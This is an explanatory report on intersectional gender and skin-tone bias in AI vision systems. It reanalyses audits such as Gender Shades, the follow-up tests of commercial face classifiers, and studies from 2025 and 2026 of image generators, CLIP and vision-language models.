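Buolamwini and Gebru classified people by skin tone instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people of the same race vary widely in tone. Default camera settings also tend to suit lighter skin, so tone itself might affect the software. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. It has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Three annotators, including the researchers, rated the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final ratings.

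The Fitzpatrick scale is coarse for most of the world's population, because three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. The audit grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", so a rating that was off by one type put a person in the wrong group only at the border between III and IV.

The Monk scale has ten tones. The *DrawL* study of image generators used it, and so does *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), a bias test for models that answer questions about pictures. A finer scale can reveal more, but it leaves fewer people at each tone. Even if every tone were equally common, ten tones and two genders would split the 1,270 politicians into groups of about 64.

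### What the overall accuracy hid

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asian and Western countries tend to work better on their own local populations. The table shows how often each product gave the wrong gender.

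| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper's published figures are consistent with each other only if its error rate for women has the ordinary meaning, the share of women whom the software labelled male. But the paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men. The paper seems to have swapped the names of the two measures, which doesn't affect the findings.

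For IBM's product,

gender gap with darker skin = 34.7 − 12.0 = 22.7 points

gender gap with lighter skin = 7.1 − 0.3 = 6.8 points

interaction = 22.7 − 6.8 = 15.9 points

The interaction is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it reverses when the gender gap is measured as a ratio. IBM's error rate for women was 2.9 times the rate for men among darker-skinned people and about 24 times the rate for men among lighter-skinned people.

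The ratio of women's to men's error rates is a poor guide here. The 0.3% error rate among 385 lighter-skinned men represents a single mistake, and a second would have cut the ratio from 24 to about 14. If the effects of gender and skin tone multiplied, the error rate for darker-skinned women would be 12.0% × (7.1/0.3), or 284%, which is impossible. For Microsoft, the ratio among lighter-skinned people is undefined because the software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

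Face++ gives the clearest example of an interaction between gender and skin tone. Its error rate was almost the same for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men (0.7% and 0.8%), but it was 28.5 points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women. Firm A's hiring had the same pattern, with the whole racial gap among women, and this pattern would be an interaction on any scale of measurement.

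A customer who saw only IBM's overall accuracy of 87.9% could not have known that the software misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors. The problem would have been even harder to see in the older collections. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5% on a collection with IJB-A's mix of people, compared with 12.1% on the benchmark of politicians.

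The ranking fits double jeopardy, and mistaking Black women for men is the kind of error that intersectional invisibility predicts. But commercial speech recognisers made the most mistakes on Black men, so women of disadvantaged groups do not always get the worst service from AI.

### What the named companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies before publishing them. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

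| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not make the software fairer by making it less accurate for everyone else.

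Amazon and Kairos performed much as the named companies had a year earlier. VentureBeat reports that Amazon's software misclassified 19% of all women. Together with the other published figures, that implies error rates of about 7% for lighter-skinned women and about 1% for darker-skinned men. It also implies that the gap in error rates between darker- and lighter-skinned people was roughly 23 points larger among women than among men.

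The contrast suggests that naming companies publicly made them act, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their software to the benchmark, since anyone could download the same politicians' portraits even though the researchers had not shared the collection.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), most of them from IBM, built a close copy of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark with 1,204 portraits and used it to test the version of IBM's software available in August 2018. The software misclassified the gender of 17.5% of darker-skinned women, 0.7% of darker-skinned men, 1.5% of lighter-skinned women and 0.5% of lighter-skinned men.

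interaction = (17.5 − 0.7) − (1.5 − 0.5) = 15.8 points

IBM had halved its error rate for darker-skinned women, but the interaction (the difference between the gender gaps among darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people) had barely changed from 15.9 points in 2017. The gender gap had shrunk by 5.9 points among darker-skinned people and by 5.8 points among lighter-skinned people. A company can therefore truthfully report large improvements for the worst-served group even when the gender gap depends on skin tone as much as before.

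IBM had reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of portraits. It had counted only the labels that its software assigned with at least 99% confidence, whereas the audit counted every label.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the findings in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post by Matt Wood, who was in charge of AI at the company's cloud business. He made three main objections:

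- Gender classification is not face recognition, so mistakes in one are no measure of the other.
- The paper did not state a confidence threshold, the level of confidence below which a user should ignore a label.
- The researchers had tested an old version. Amazon had since run its newest version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

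The first objection is correct but limited. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same distinction but accepted that some systems had worked less well on darker and female faces. Buolamwini replied that companies should check for harmful bias in every system that analyses faces, according to Biometric Update. Later evidence supported her concern about recognition too. In a 2019 test of 189 face recognition algorithms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false matches were often far more common for Black and Asian people than for white people, and regularly most common for African American women.

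Confidence thresholds are a weaker defence, because they only help if customers use them. Amazon recommended a 99% threshold to police forces that use face recognition, but a sheriff's office in Washington County told the news site Gizmodo that it set no threshold. A threshold can also hide a gap between groups. IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women in the 2017 audit, so ignoring uncertain labels would remove many of its mistakes but leave more of these women without a label. A fair comparison needs both the error rate and the share of each group left unlabelled.

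Amazon's own test was large enough to detect a gap near 30 points. Either the new version was much better, the images were easier, or the threshold removed most of the mistakes. Wood's post doesn't give error rates for women and men within each ethnic group, so readers can't tell which explanation is right or calculate the interaction between gender and ethnicity. SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased* adds that Buolamwini had sent Amazon preliminary results seven months earlier and received no answer. When she and Raji tested the product again a couple of months later, it had not improved.

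A group of AI researchers then wrote an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to the police. According to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*, the researchers called Amazon's response "disappointing".

### Whether skin tone causes the mistakes

An audit can show that software makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women without showing that dark skin causes the mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru said so, and suggested that skin tone might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

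Muthukumar and colleagues tested this by changing skin tone alone. They found that almost all the difference between light and dark skin in the portraits was in brightness, not hue, so they could lighten or darken a person's skin while leaving the hair, features and expression unchanged. One method changed the brightness of every skin pixel by the same amount. A slower but more realistic method matched the distribution of brightness across the skin to that of someone with a different skin tone.

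IBM's software gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Lightening the skin changed this score by at most 0.1 for 87% of the darker-skinned women with the simple method and 77% with the realistic one. Depending on the method, the software labeled 5 or 9 of 212 women correctly only after lightening. Darkening the 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new mistakes with one method and 2 with the other.

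The team concludes that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. The evidence for a small effect is stronger than that suggests, because the software had misclassified only about 37 of the 212 women before their skin was lightened. The realistic lightening method therefore corrected up to 9 of those errors, or about a quarter, although it may also have made some correct labels wrong. It also moved the average score slightly but significantly towards "female". But 9 of 212 women is only about 4 percentage points, so most of the 16-point gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women must have another cause.

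The team tested IBM's software after the company had updated it, so the 2017 version may have been more sensitive to skin tone. Lightening a photograph can't restore detail that the camera lost by underexposing a dark face, so the experiment rules out pixel brightness as the main cause, but not poor exposure.

Software can misclassify darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned women even if skin tone does not cause the errors. Suppose that a program ignores skin tone and mistakes 20% of short-haired women, but no long-haired women, for men. In the IBM team's portraits, 72% of darker-skinned women and 46% of lighter-skinned women had short hair. The program would therefore misclassify 14.4% of the darker-skinned women and 9.2% of the lighter-skinned women, and lightening the skin in every photograph would not change either rate.

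The cause matters mainly because it affects which remedy would work. In this example, adding photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data would help only if many of them had short hair. The IBM team therefore recommends training data that vary in profession, culture and economic status as well as ethnicity.

### Hair, make-up and expression

Of the 33 misclassified women the IBM team examined, 29 had short hair, so short hair seemed a likely cause of the errors. The team then compared accuracy by hair length.

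| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Hair length clearly matters, but it can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy was lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women with hair of the same length. If short hair had been as rare among darker-skinned women as among lighter-skinned women, their accuracy would have risen from about 80% to 84%, closing a little under a third of the gap. These figures are approximate, since the table works out to more mistakes than the team reports elsewhere.

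Muthukumar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to remove the hair. One correctly classified 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women, and a better one correctly classified 82% and 98%. A gap can therefore arise without any information about hair. They infer that hair is unimportant, but the result does not rule out that hair affected the classifications made by IBM's product, which could use it.

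They then looked for the smallest part of each picture from which another classifier would still give the same label. For women, it was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with colours that looked like make-up. For men, it was the nose and forehead. The classifier had learned from photographs of celebrities, who tend to wear more make-up than other people. It may have treated make-up as a sign of being a woman, and the lips and cheekbones of women of European descent as the standard for all women. This is plausible but untested, because the method shows what is enough for a correct label, not what caused the wrong ones. Adding and removing make-up in the same photographs would be a better test.

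More recent work uses artificial faces, which let researchers request one change at a time. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) asked image generators for women with different expressions and levels of attractiveness, then ran three free classifiers on the pictures. With one generator, InsightFace correctly classified 84.8% of "happy" women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. DeepFace's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 11.3%. Both were also least accurate on Black women.

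The generator may have drawn unhappy women with more masculine faces, which would explain some of the classifiers' errors. But most of the women were probably recognisable, since the accuracy of the third classifier, FairFace, stayed at 95.5% or higher. FairFace was trained on photographs balanced by race, gender and age, and its accuracy suggests that neither an unhappy expression nor dark skin makes a face inherently hard to classify.

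### People whom a two-way label cannot fit

All of these audits count a label as correct if it matches the person's recorded gender, which is always female or male. Critics object that such software misclassifies non-binary people by design, because it has no correct label for them. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues tested commercial services on photographs of people who had described their own gender online. They reported in 2019 that the services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all.

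The audits share some of this problem. Buolamwini and Gebru decided each politician's gender from names, titles such as "Mr" and appearance. They call the companies' two categories reductionist, and they found no explanation of whether the products were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. According to VentureBeat, the open letter to Amazon made a similar criticism and cited Os Keyes, who had found that research on gender recognition rarely considered transgender people.

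A benchmark without transgender and non-binary people cannot measure these mistakes. If 1% of a product's users were non-binary, a classifier with a perfect score on the politicians would be wrong about at least 1% of users. The mistakes may also interact with race. A transgender woman with darker skin could face both the errors that affect transgender people and those that affect darker-skinned women. Measuring this combined effect would require far larger groups than these studies have.

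Better accuracy would not make every use of the software acceptable either. Buolamwini warned in her testimony that software able to detect gender or skin type can help the police profile people. But auditors need some record of gender to check whether a system fails women. Asking people to state their own gender avoids most of this conflict, because auditors can then measure bias without guessing anyone's gender from a picture.

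Several companies have stopped offering gender labels. IBM left the facial analysis market in 2020. That year, Google removed labels such as "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service, saying that appearance does not reveal a person's gender. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender labels from its face service, even though it had nearly eliminated the errors that the first audit found.

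### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The best free tools now classify gender very accurately, but researchers still use others that do much worse. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested three of these tools on the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits. FairFace was right 97% of the time, InsightFace 87% and DeepFace 81%. The choice of tool also affects studies of image generators, which often use these classifiers to label the people in the pictures. However, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that even DeepFace was 93% accurate on generated faces.

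Software that is 97% accurate overall can still have a serious gap in accuracy between groups. If a test has four groups of equal size and the software makes mistakes on only one of them, that group's error rate is 12%.

Many people now show a picture to a general chatbot instead of using a dedicated classifier. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked such models to identify the gender of people in about 2,000 photographs, 142 for each gender in each of seven racial groups. Three standard models had small gender gaps in accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL was 3.2 points more accurate for women, while InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 were 1.0 and 2.7 points more accurate for men.

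The gaps were much larger in some *diffusion* models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The table shows women's accuracy minus men's for photographs cropped tightly around the face and for photographs that include more of the surroundings.

| Diffusion model | Tight crop | Loose crop |
|---|---|---|
| LaViDa-Dream | +13.5 points | +5.8 points |
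| LaViDa-LLaDA | +10.3 points | +3.7 points |
| MMaDA | −23.3 points | +0.1 points |

Using a looser crop of the same people almost entirely removed MMaDA's gap. The model may use hair, clothing or other surroundings when they are in the frame, which fits the evidence that hair affects gender classification. An audit that uses only one crop could therefore report a severe bias against women or none, depending on the crop.

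The main results break accuracy down by gender and by race, but not by both together, so they don't show whether the models are still least accurate for Black women. With 142 photographs in each group, the estimated interaction between race and gender would have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points if the models were right about 95% of the time. The test could detect a gap as large as those found in 2017, but probably not one of 5 points.

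Chatbots may also refuse to answer. *FaceXBench* (2025) gave GPT-4o only 46.9% in its "Bias & Fairness" category, but found that the model had often declined to answer because of its safety training. The category combines questions about age, gender and race (*FaceLLM*, 2025), and *FaceXBench* treats low scores in it as a sign of bias towards certain groups. But a model that refused every question about gender would score zero on those questions without misclassifying anyone. A low score could also come from doing equally badly on every group, with no gap between them.

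NIST ran an official test of gender classification in 2015, three years before *Gender Shades*. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, all nine algorithms tested were less accurate on women, by 1.8% to 12.5%. The test used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten countries was in Africa or the Caribbean, so it could not have detected the gap that *Gender Shades* later found.

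*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that avoids several problems of earlier ones. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented to this use, were paid and stated their own pronouns. *FHIBE*, a post about the dataset, reports that CLIP, a widely used image-text encoder, misgendered people because of their hairstyle and presentation. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that some models were less accurate for people who use "she", and that tests on the dataset suggested women's more varied hairstyles as a reason.

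Even this dataset is small for intersectional questions. Dividing it by pronoun, age, detailed ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, half of which have nine photographs or fewer. One mistake in a group of nine changes its error rate by 11 percentage points. Dividing it only by gender, age and skin tone produces 92 groups with a median of 42 photographs. That is enough to find failures as large as those of 2017, but not to show that the smaller gaps have disappeared.

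## Gender and skin tone in image generators and image-text encoders

An image generator creates the faces it shows, unlike a gender classifier, which labels faces in existing pictures. Researchers can therefore measure which groups a generator leaves out by prompting it for "a person" and counting who appears. Many generators use an image-text encoder to process the prompt, and researchers have tested those encoders for bias too.

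### How CLIP scores a picture against a phrase

CLIP, the encoder that misgendered people because of their hairstyles, has one part that turns pictures into embeddings and another that does the same for phrases. Training on pictures and their captions brought the embeddings of matching pairs close together. To score a picture against "a photo of a nurse", a program calculates the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. To use CLIP as a gender classifier, the program scores a face against "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and picks the phrase with the higher score.

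Stable Diffusion, a family of generators that anyone can download, has used CLIP's text half to read prompts. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, describe how the text steers the picture. The generator starts from random noise, estimates how much of the image is noise, removes a little, and repeats. At each step it makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

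noise estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A larger s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. If CLIP's embedding of "nurse" leans towards women, the word can affect the gender of the person shown as well as the uniform.

### White men compared with Black women

Friedrich and colleagues tested CLIP with the image Embedding Association Test, which applies WEAT's formulas to sets of pictures instead of lists of words. A positive effect below means pictures of the first group are closer to the first attribute.

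| Attributes | Men and women | White men and Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Science and arts | 0.63 (p = 0.003) | 1.48 (p = 0.05) |
| Engineering and caregiving | 0.57 (p = 0.005) | 1.57 (p = 0.05) |
| Career and family | 0.58 (p = 0.01) | 0.99 (p = 0.10) |

They conclude that skin colour amplifies the gender bias. But the second comparison changes race and gender together, as Guo and Caliskan's tests on text did, so it can't show whether the two interact. Firms A and B had the same 20-point gap between white men and Black women, although only firm A's came from an interaction. Comparing white men with white women, and Black men with Black women, would show which pattern CLIP follows. Race and gender would interact if the gender gap in average association scores differed between the two comparisons, whereas an equal gap would mean that CLIP has two biases that add up.

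The larger effects also have higher p-values, which suggests that they were calculated from far fewer pictures. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with 30 to 40 pictures of each gender in the first column, but only about three of each group in the second. With three pictures per group, an effect size has a standard error of around 0.8, so even the rise from 0.6 to 1.5 could be due to chance.

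*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the test's whole collection contains about 200 pictures for 15 tests. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports significant biases in some categories even for an untrained network with random weights, and concludes that the test's intersectional results are probably false positives. The test also uses pictures, so it measures CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not use.

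A different method trains a simple classifier to predict people's attributes from the embeddings. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) applied it to encoders trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The encoders separated ages most clearly and distinguished gender mainly among middle-aged faces. A gender test that used only young faces could therefore miss much of what such an encoder has learned about gender.

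### Whom two commercial generators draw

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures with four prompts that mention no gender or race. The two generators each made 400 pictures per prompt, for a combined total of 3,200, and DeepFace labelled the gender of each face.

To measure skin tone, Balestri first corrected each picture's colours, using the brightest background pixels to estimate the lighting. A program then removed the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, grouped the remaining skin pixels by colour, and averaged the largest groups. It matched the result to the nearest tone on the Monk scale, where higher values are darker, and on two other scales.

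| Prompt | GPT, women | GPT, skin tone | Gemini, women | Gemini, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 3.50 | 86.5% | 4.16 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 3.52 | 99.0% | 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 3.85 | 89.8% | 4.46 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 3.42 | 99.5% | 4.49 |

By default, women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images and 29.4% of those in GPT's. Changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt shifted GPT's images from almost entirely male to mostly female.

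Balestri reports that the generated women had darker skin than the generated men, but warns that make-up and lighting may explain part of the difference. The generators often gave women blush and warm-toned make-up on the cheeks, which the program counted as skin. Men more often appeared in flatter, cooler light. Measuring only the forehead could reduce the effect of blush.

Another possible explanation is that the generator that produced most of the women also produced darker skin. Gemini supplied 76% of the women and averaged 4.56 on the Monk scale, while GPT supplied 92% of the men and averaged 3.57. Even if women and men had identical skin tones within each generator, the women would average about 0.7 steps darker when the pictures were pooled. The paper's tables give skin tone by generator and prompt but not by gender, so they can't be used to check this.

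GPT's own results give little sign that it depicted women with darker skin. The prompt "someone" produced far more images of women than "a human being" did, but the average skin tone was slightly lighter (3.42 against 3.50), a difference well within chance. The wording could have affected skin tone in other ways, so separate averages for women and men under each prompt would be better evidence.

DeepFace labelled more than 96% of the people in the pictures white, so the pictures can't show how gender interacts with race. It labelled 38 of the 1,600 people in GPT's pictures Black, and none of those in Gemini's.

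### Beauty prompts

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, a study with human raters. They generated 5,984 pictures from descriptions of men, women and non-binary people. The descriptions used flattering, unflattering or neutral words, as in "a woman with narrow lips". Sixty social media users in Britain rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters for each.

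They put 86.5% of the people in the three lightest of the six Fitzpatrick types. Women from neutral prompts had the lightest skin, about 0.4 types lighter than men from flattering prompts and 0.5 lighter than non-binary people from flattering prompts. But the interaction between gender and the tone of the prompt was not significant (p = 0.09 after correction), so Dinkar and colleagues treat the comparisons cautiously.

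This doesn't directly contradict Balestri's result, because the studies used different generators and prompts, and a person looking at a face may discount blush that a colour measurement includes. But the two studies don't reliably establish whether generators draw women with lighter or darker skin than men.

### Missing Black women

The clearest evidence of an interaction comes from counting people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested eight generators, four Western and four Chinese, with a prompt for a portrait of a person. FairFace labelled 1,000 faces from each. If gender, race and age were unrelated in a generator's pictures, then

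expected share of young Black women = share young × share female × share Black

Four of the generators produced too few images of Black people of either gender to test, so the table shows only the other four. "Young" here means under 40.

| Generator | Women | Black people | Young Black women expected | Young Black women drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 36.0% | 8.8% | 25 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 23 | 6 |
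| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 20.1% | 21 | 17 |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 93 | 64 |

The shortfalls for FLUX and Qwen-Image could be due to chance, but those for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Wan2.1 are too large to be. The paper treats Wan2.1 as the exception because 6.4% of its faces were young Black women, compared with 5.3% of the world's population. But Wan2.1 has one of the clearest shortfalls relative to its own totals for women and for Black people.

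Age explains little of this, at least for Wan2.1. Only 19 of its 1,000 faces were 40 or older. Even if all 19 were Black women, the total number of Black women would be 83, fewer than the 94 expected from its shares of women and Black people.

Both generators therefore drew women less often among Black people than among everyone else. The intersectional invisibility hypothesis, that people picture a typical Black person as a man, predicts this pattern. The paper's headline figure, that young Black women appear at a quarter of their share of the world's population, is weaker evidence for the hypothesis because it also includes the generators that drew hardly any Black people.

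### Newer generators

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, which the table lists from oldest to newest. Each model generated 2,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, using five prompt wordings such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". The stereotype score is how far the percentage of men is from 50, averaged over occupations. Sensitivity to wording is the standard deviation of the percentage of men across the five wordings.

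| Generator | Men | Stereotype score | White people | Sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 56.7% | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 57.1% | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 60.7% | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 62.0% | 13.3 |

By this score, gender stereotyping rose and then fell back to where it started. But the score measures distance from an even split, so a generator that matched the US workforce by making 87% of nurses women would score 37 for nurses. Compared with workforce data, the newest generator did best of the four, underrepresenting women by 20 percentage points on average, against 27 for the oldest and 31 for XL. Whether newer generators are fairer on gender therefore depends on whether their images should show an even split or match the workforce.

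The share of white people rose by 5.3 points, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size but small compared with the errors in DeepFace's racial labels. Some of the sensitivity to wording is chance, because each wording produced only 20 pictures per occupation. For an occupation that was 90% men, chance would give a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The rise from 9.6 to 13.3 is harder to dismiss as chance, because the oldest and newest generators had nearly the same stereotype score.

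The language of a prompt can greatly change how often an image generator draws women. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that Kolors, a Chinese generator, drew women 46.2% of the time when the prompt was in English and 0.3% of the time when it was in Chinese, although neither prompt mentioned gender.

Gupta and Brown report gender and race separately, so their results don't show whether the growing white majority was the same among women and men. It may have differed, because *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found that naming one attribute in a prompt increased the skew in the others. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. An editor who adds "female" to prompts to get more varied pictures could therefore end up with more women and less racial variety.

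Park and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the uneven progress. Many recent generators replace encoders like CLIP with a language model that interprets the prompt according to built-in instructions. Of the eight generators they tested, the four that worked this way followed prompts more closely but had more demographic skew. Removing the built-in instructions reduced the skew slightly, and having the language model write new instructions for each prompt reduced it more. A fixed instruction to be fair made the skew worse in both generators where they tried it.

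*BiasConnect* (2025) measures this side effect by specifying each gender in turn in a prompt and recording how the age or ethnicity of the people in the pictures changes. For example, balancing gender can make the ages less varied. A follow-up, *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), labels the people using a model that answers questions about pictures. If pictures of "a woman pilot" have a different racial mix from pictures of "a man pilot", gender and race are related in the generator's output, which is the kind of dependence that the count of young Black women showed.

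### Automatic labels and human raters

Nearly all of these results depend on software that guesses gender and race from faces, and that software can have the same bias the researchers are trying to measure. Suppose a generator drew 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men, and the classifier mistook 20 of the Black women for men. The researchers would count 80 Black women and 120 Black men, and would wrongly attribute to the generator an interaction between race and gender that came from the classifier.

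The shortage of Black women is probably real rather than a result of FairFace's labeling errors. To account for the Stable Diffusion 3.5 result, FairFace would have had to mislabel about three-quarters of the young Black women, but in the paper's own check, FairFace's gender labels on generated faces were almost always right. To account for the Wan2.1 result, it would have had to mislabel nearly a third, which is about the error rate of the worst commercial products in 2017 but far above FairFace's.

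Balestri's results contain a similar check. DeepFace labelled only 0.5% of Gemini's pictures of "someone" as men and 0.8% of GPT's pictures of "a human being" as women, so it can't often have been wrong about those faces. But nearly all of them were white, so the results give little information about DeepFace's accuracy on darker skin.

Labels for race are less accurate. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* found that FairFace and CLIP labelled the race of generated faces correctly about 95% to 96% of the time, and DeepFace 88%, where "correct" meant matching the race specified in the prompt. If a generator produces only stereotypical Black faces, a classifier may be more accurate on them than on real faces, which vary more. The three tools also agreed closely with one another, but this is weak evidence of accuracy if they make the same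 mistakes.

Using CLIP to evaluate a generator's output is most circular when the generator itself relies on CLIP. Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP to find 1.83 million pictures of people at work in Stable Diffusion's training data, then compared the share of women in them with the share in generated pictures. The generator exaggerated the gender imbalance for 56% of occupations. They acknowledge that CLIP's bias may have affected which pictures the search found. If CLIP recognises male engineers more readily than female ones, the search will overstate the share of men among engineers in the training data.

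Human raters avoid some of these problems. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace's gender labels for 50 pictures against one reviewer's judgement. The two agreed on 48, but 50 pictures are too few to compare error rates for Black and white women. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 people identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. The study combined those three groups into one category, so its results don't show how women in each group fare.

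Dinkar and colleagues' raters agreed much more about skin tone than about social class, scoring 0.77 and 0.23 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They tended to judge women in images generated from neutral prompts to be of higher class than men, but with so little agreement about class, it is hard to say what they were responding to.

Attractiveness is also hard to measure automatically. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared three automatic scores with the ratings of 550 Americans and found correlations of 0.48 to 0.61, so the scores explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in the ratings. The attractiveness classifier in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* misclassified 22.7% of women and 9.3% of men. This difference in error rates could easily create or hide a gender gap in the results.

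### Matched photographs

Researchers can avoid automatic labels by choosing the race and gender of each face themselves, then testing how a model judges it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, using 48 photographs of people in six occupations, such as doctor and cook. They used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, covering five races and two genders, by changing the face and keeping the clothes, pose and background almost the same.

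Chen and colleagues tested five models that accept both pictures and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, they showed the model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose who earned more. They counted a choice only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order. The models usually chose men over women, and chose nearly every other group over Black women. But when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, the models tended to choose women.

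The income result fits double jeopardy, but a forced choice is a poor test for an interaction between race and gender. Gemini's choices were close to unanimous in 79% of the pairings between groups. If a model consistently applies a small penalty for being Black and another for being a woman, Black women will lose almost every time, even without an extra penalty for being both. Any extra penalty would be hard to detect because their win rate would already be near zero.

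In another task, Chen and colleagues asked models to suggest a salary in dollars, which leaves more room for differences in the answers. Each model saw a short biography with a portrait. They paired every portrait with 50 biographies for the same occupation, for 24,000 requests in all. Changing only the face changed the suggested salary, most of all for chief executives, though the size and direction of the gaps varied by model and occupation.

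The editing may have changed more than race and gender, for example by making some groups look older or less friendly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small changes of this kind remain. But matching the photographs clearly removed some of the confounding. Gemini's salary estimates for Black people differed from its overall pattern about five times as much on an existing set of ordinary photographs as on the matched ones, which suggests that clothes and surroundings can account for much of an apparent racial bias.

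The main salary results give racial and gender gaps separately. The design would allow a much more direct test of the interaction between race and gender, because every photograph exists in all four versions needed to calculate it. Averaging the interaction over the 48 photographs would cancel out differences in clothing, pose and setting, and the spread between photographs would show how much the result depends on the particular pictures.
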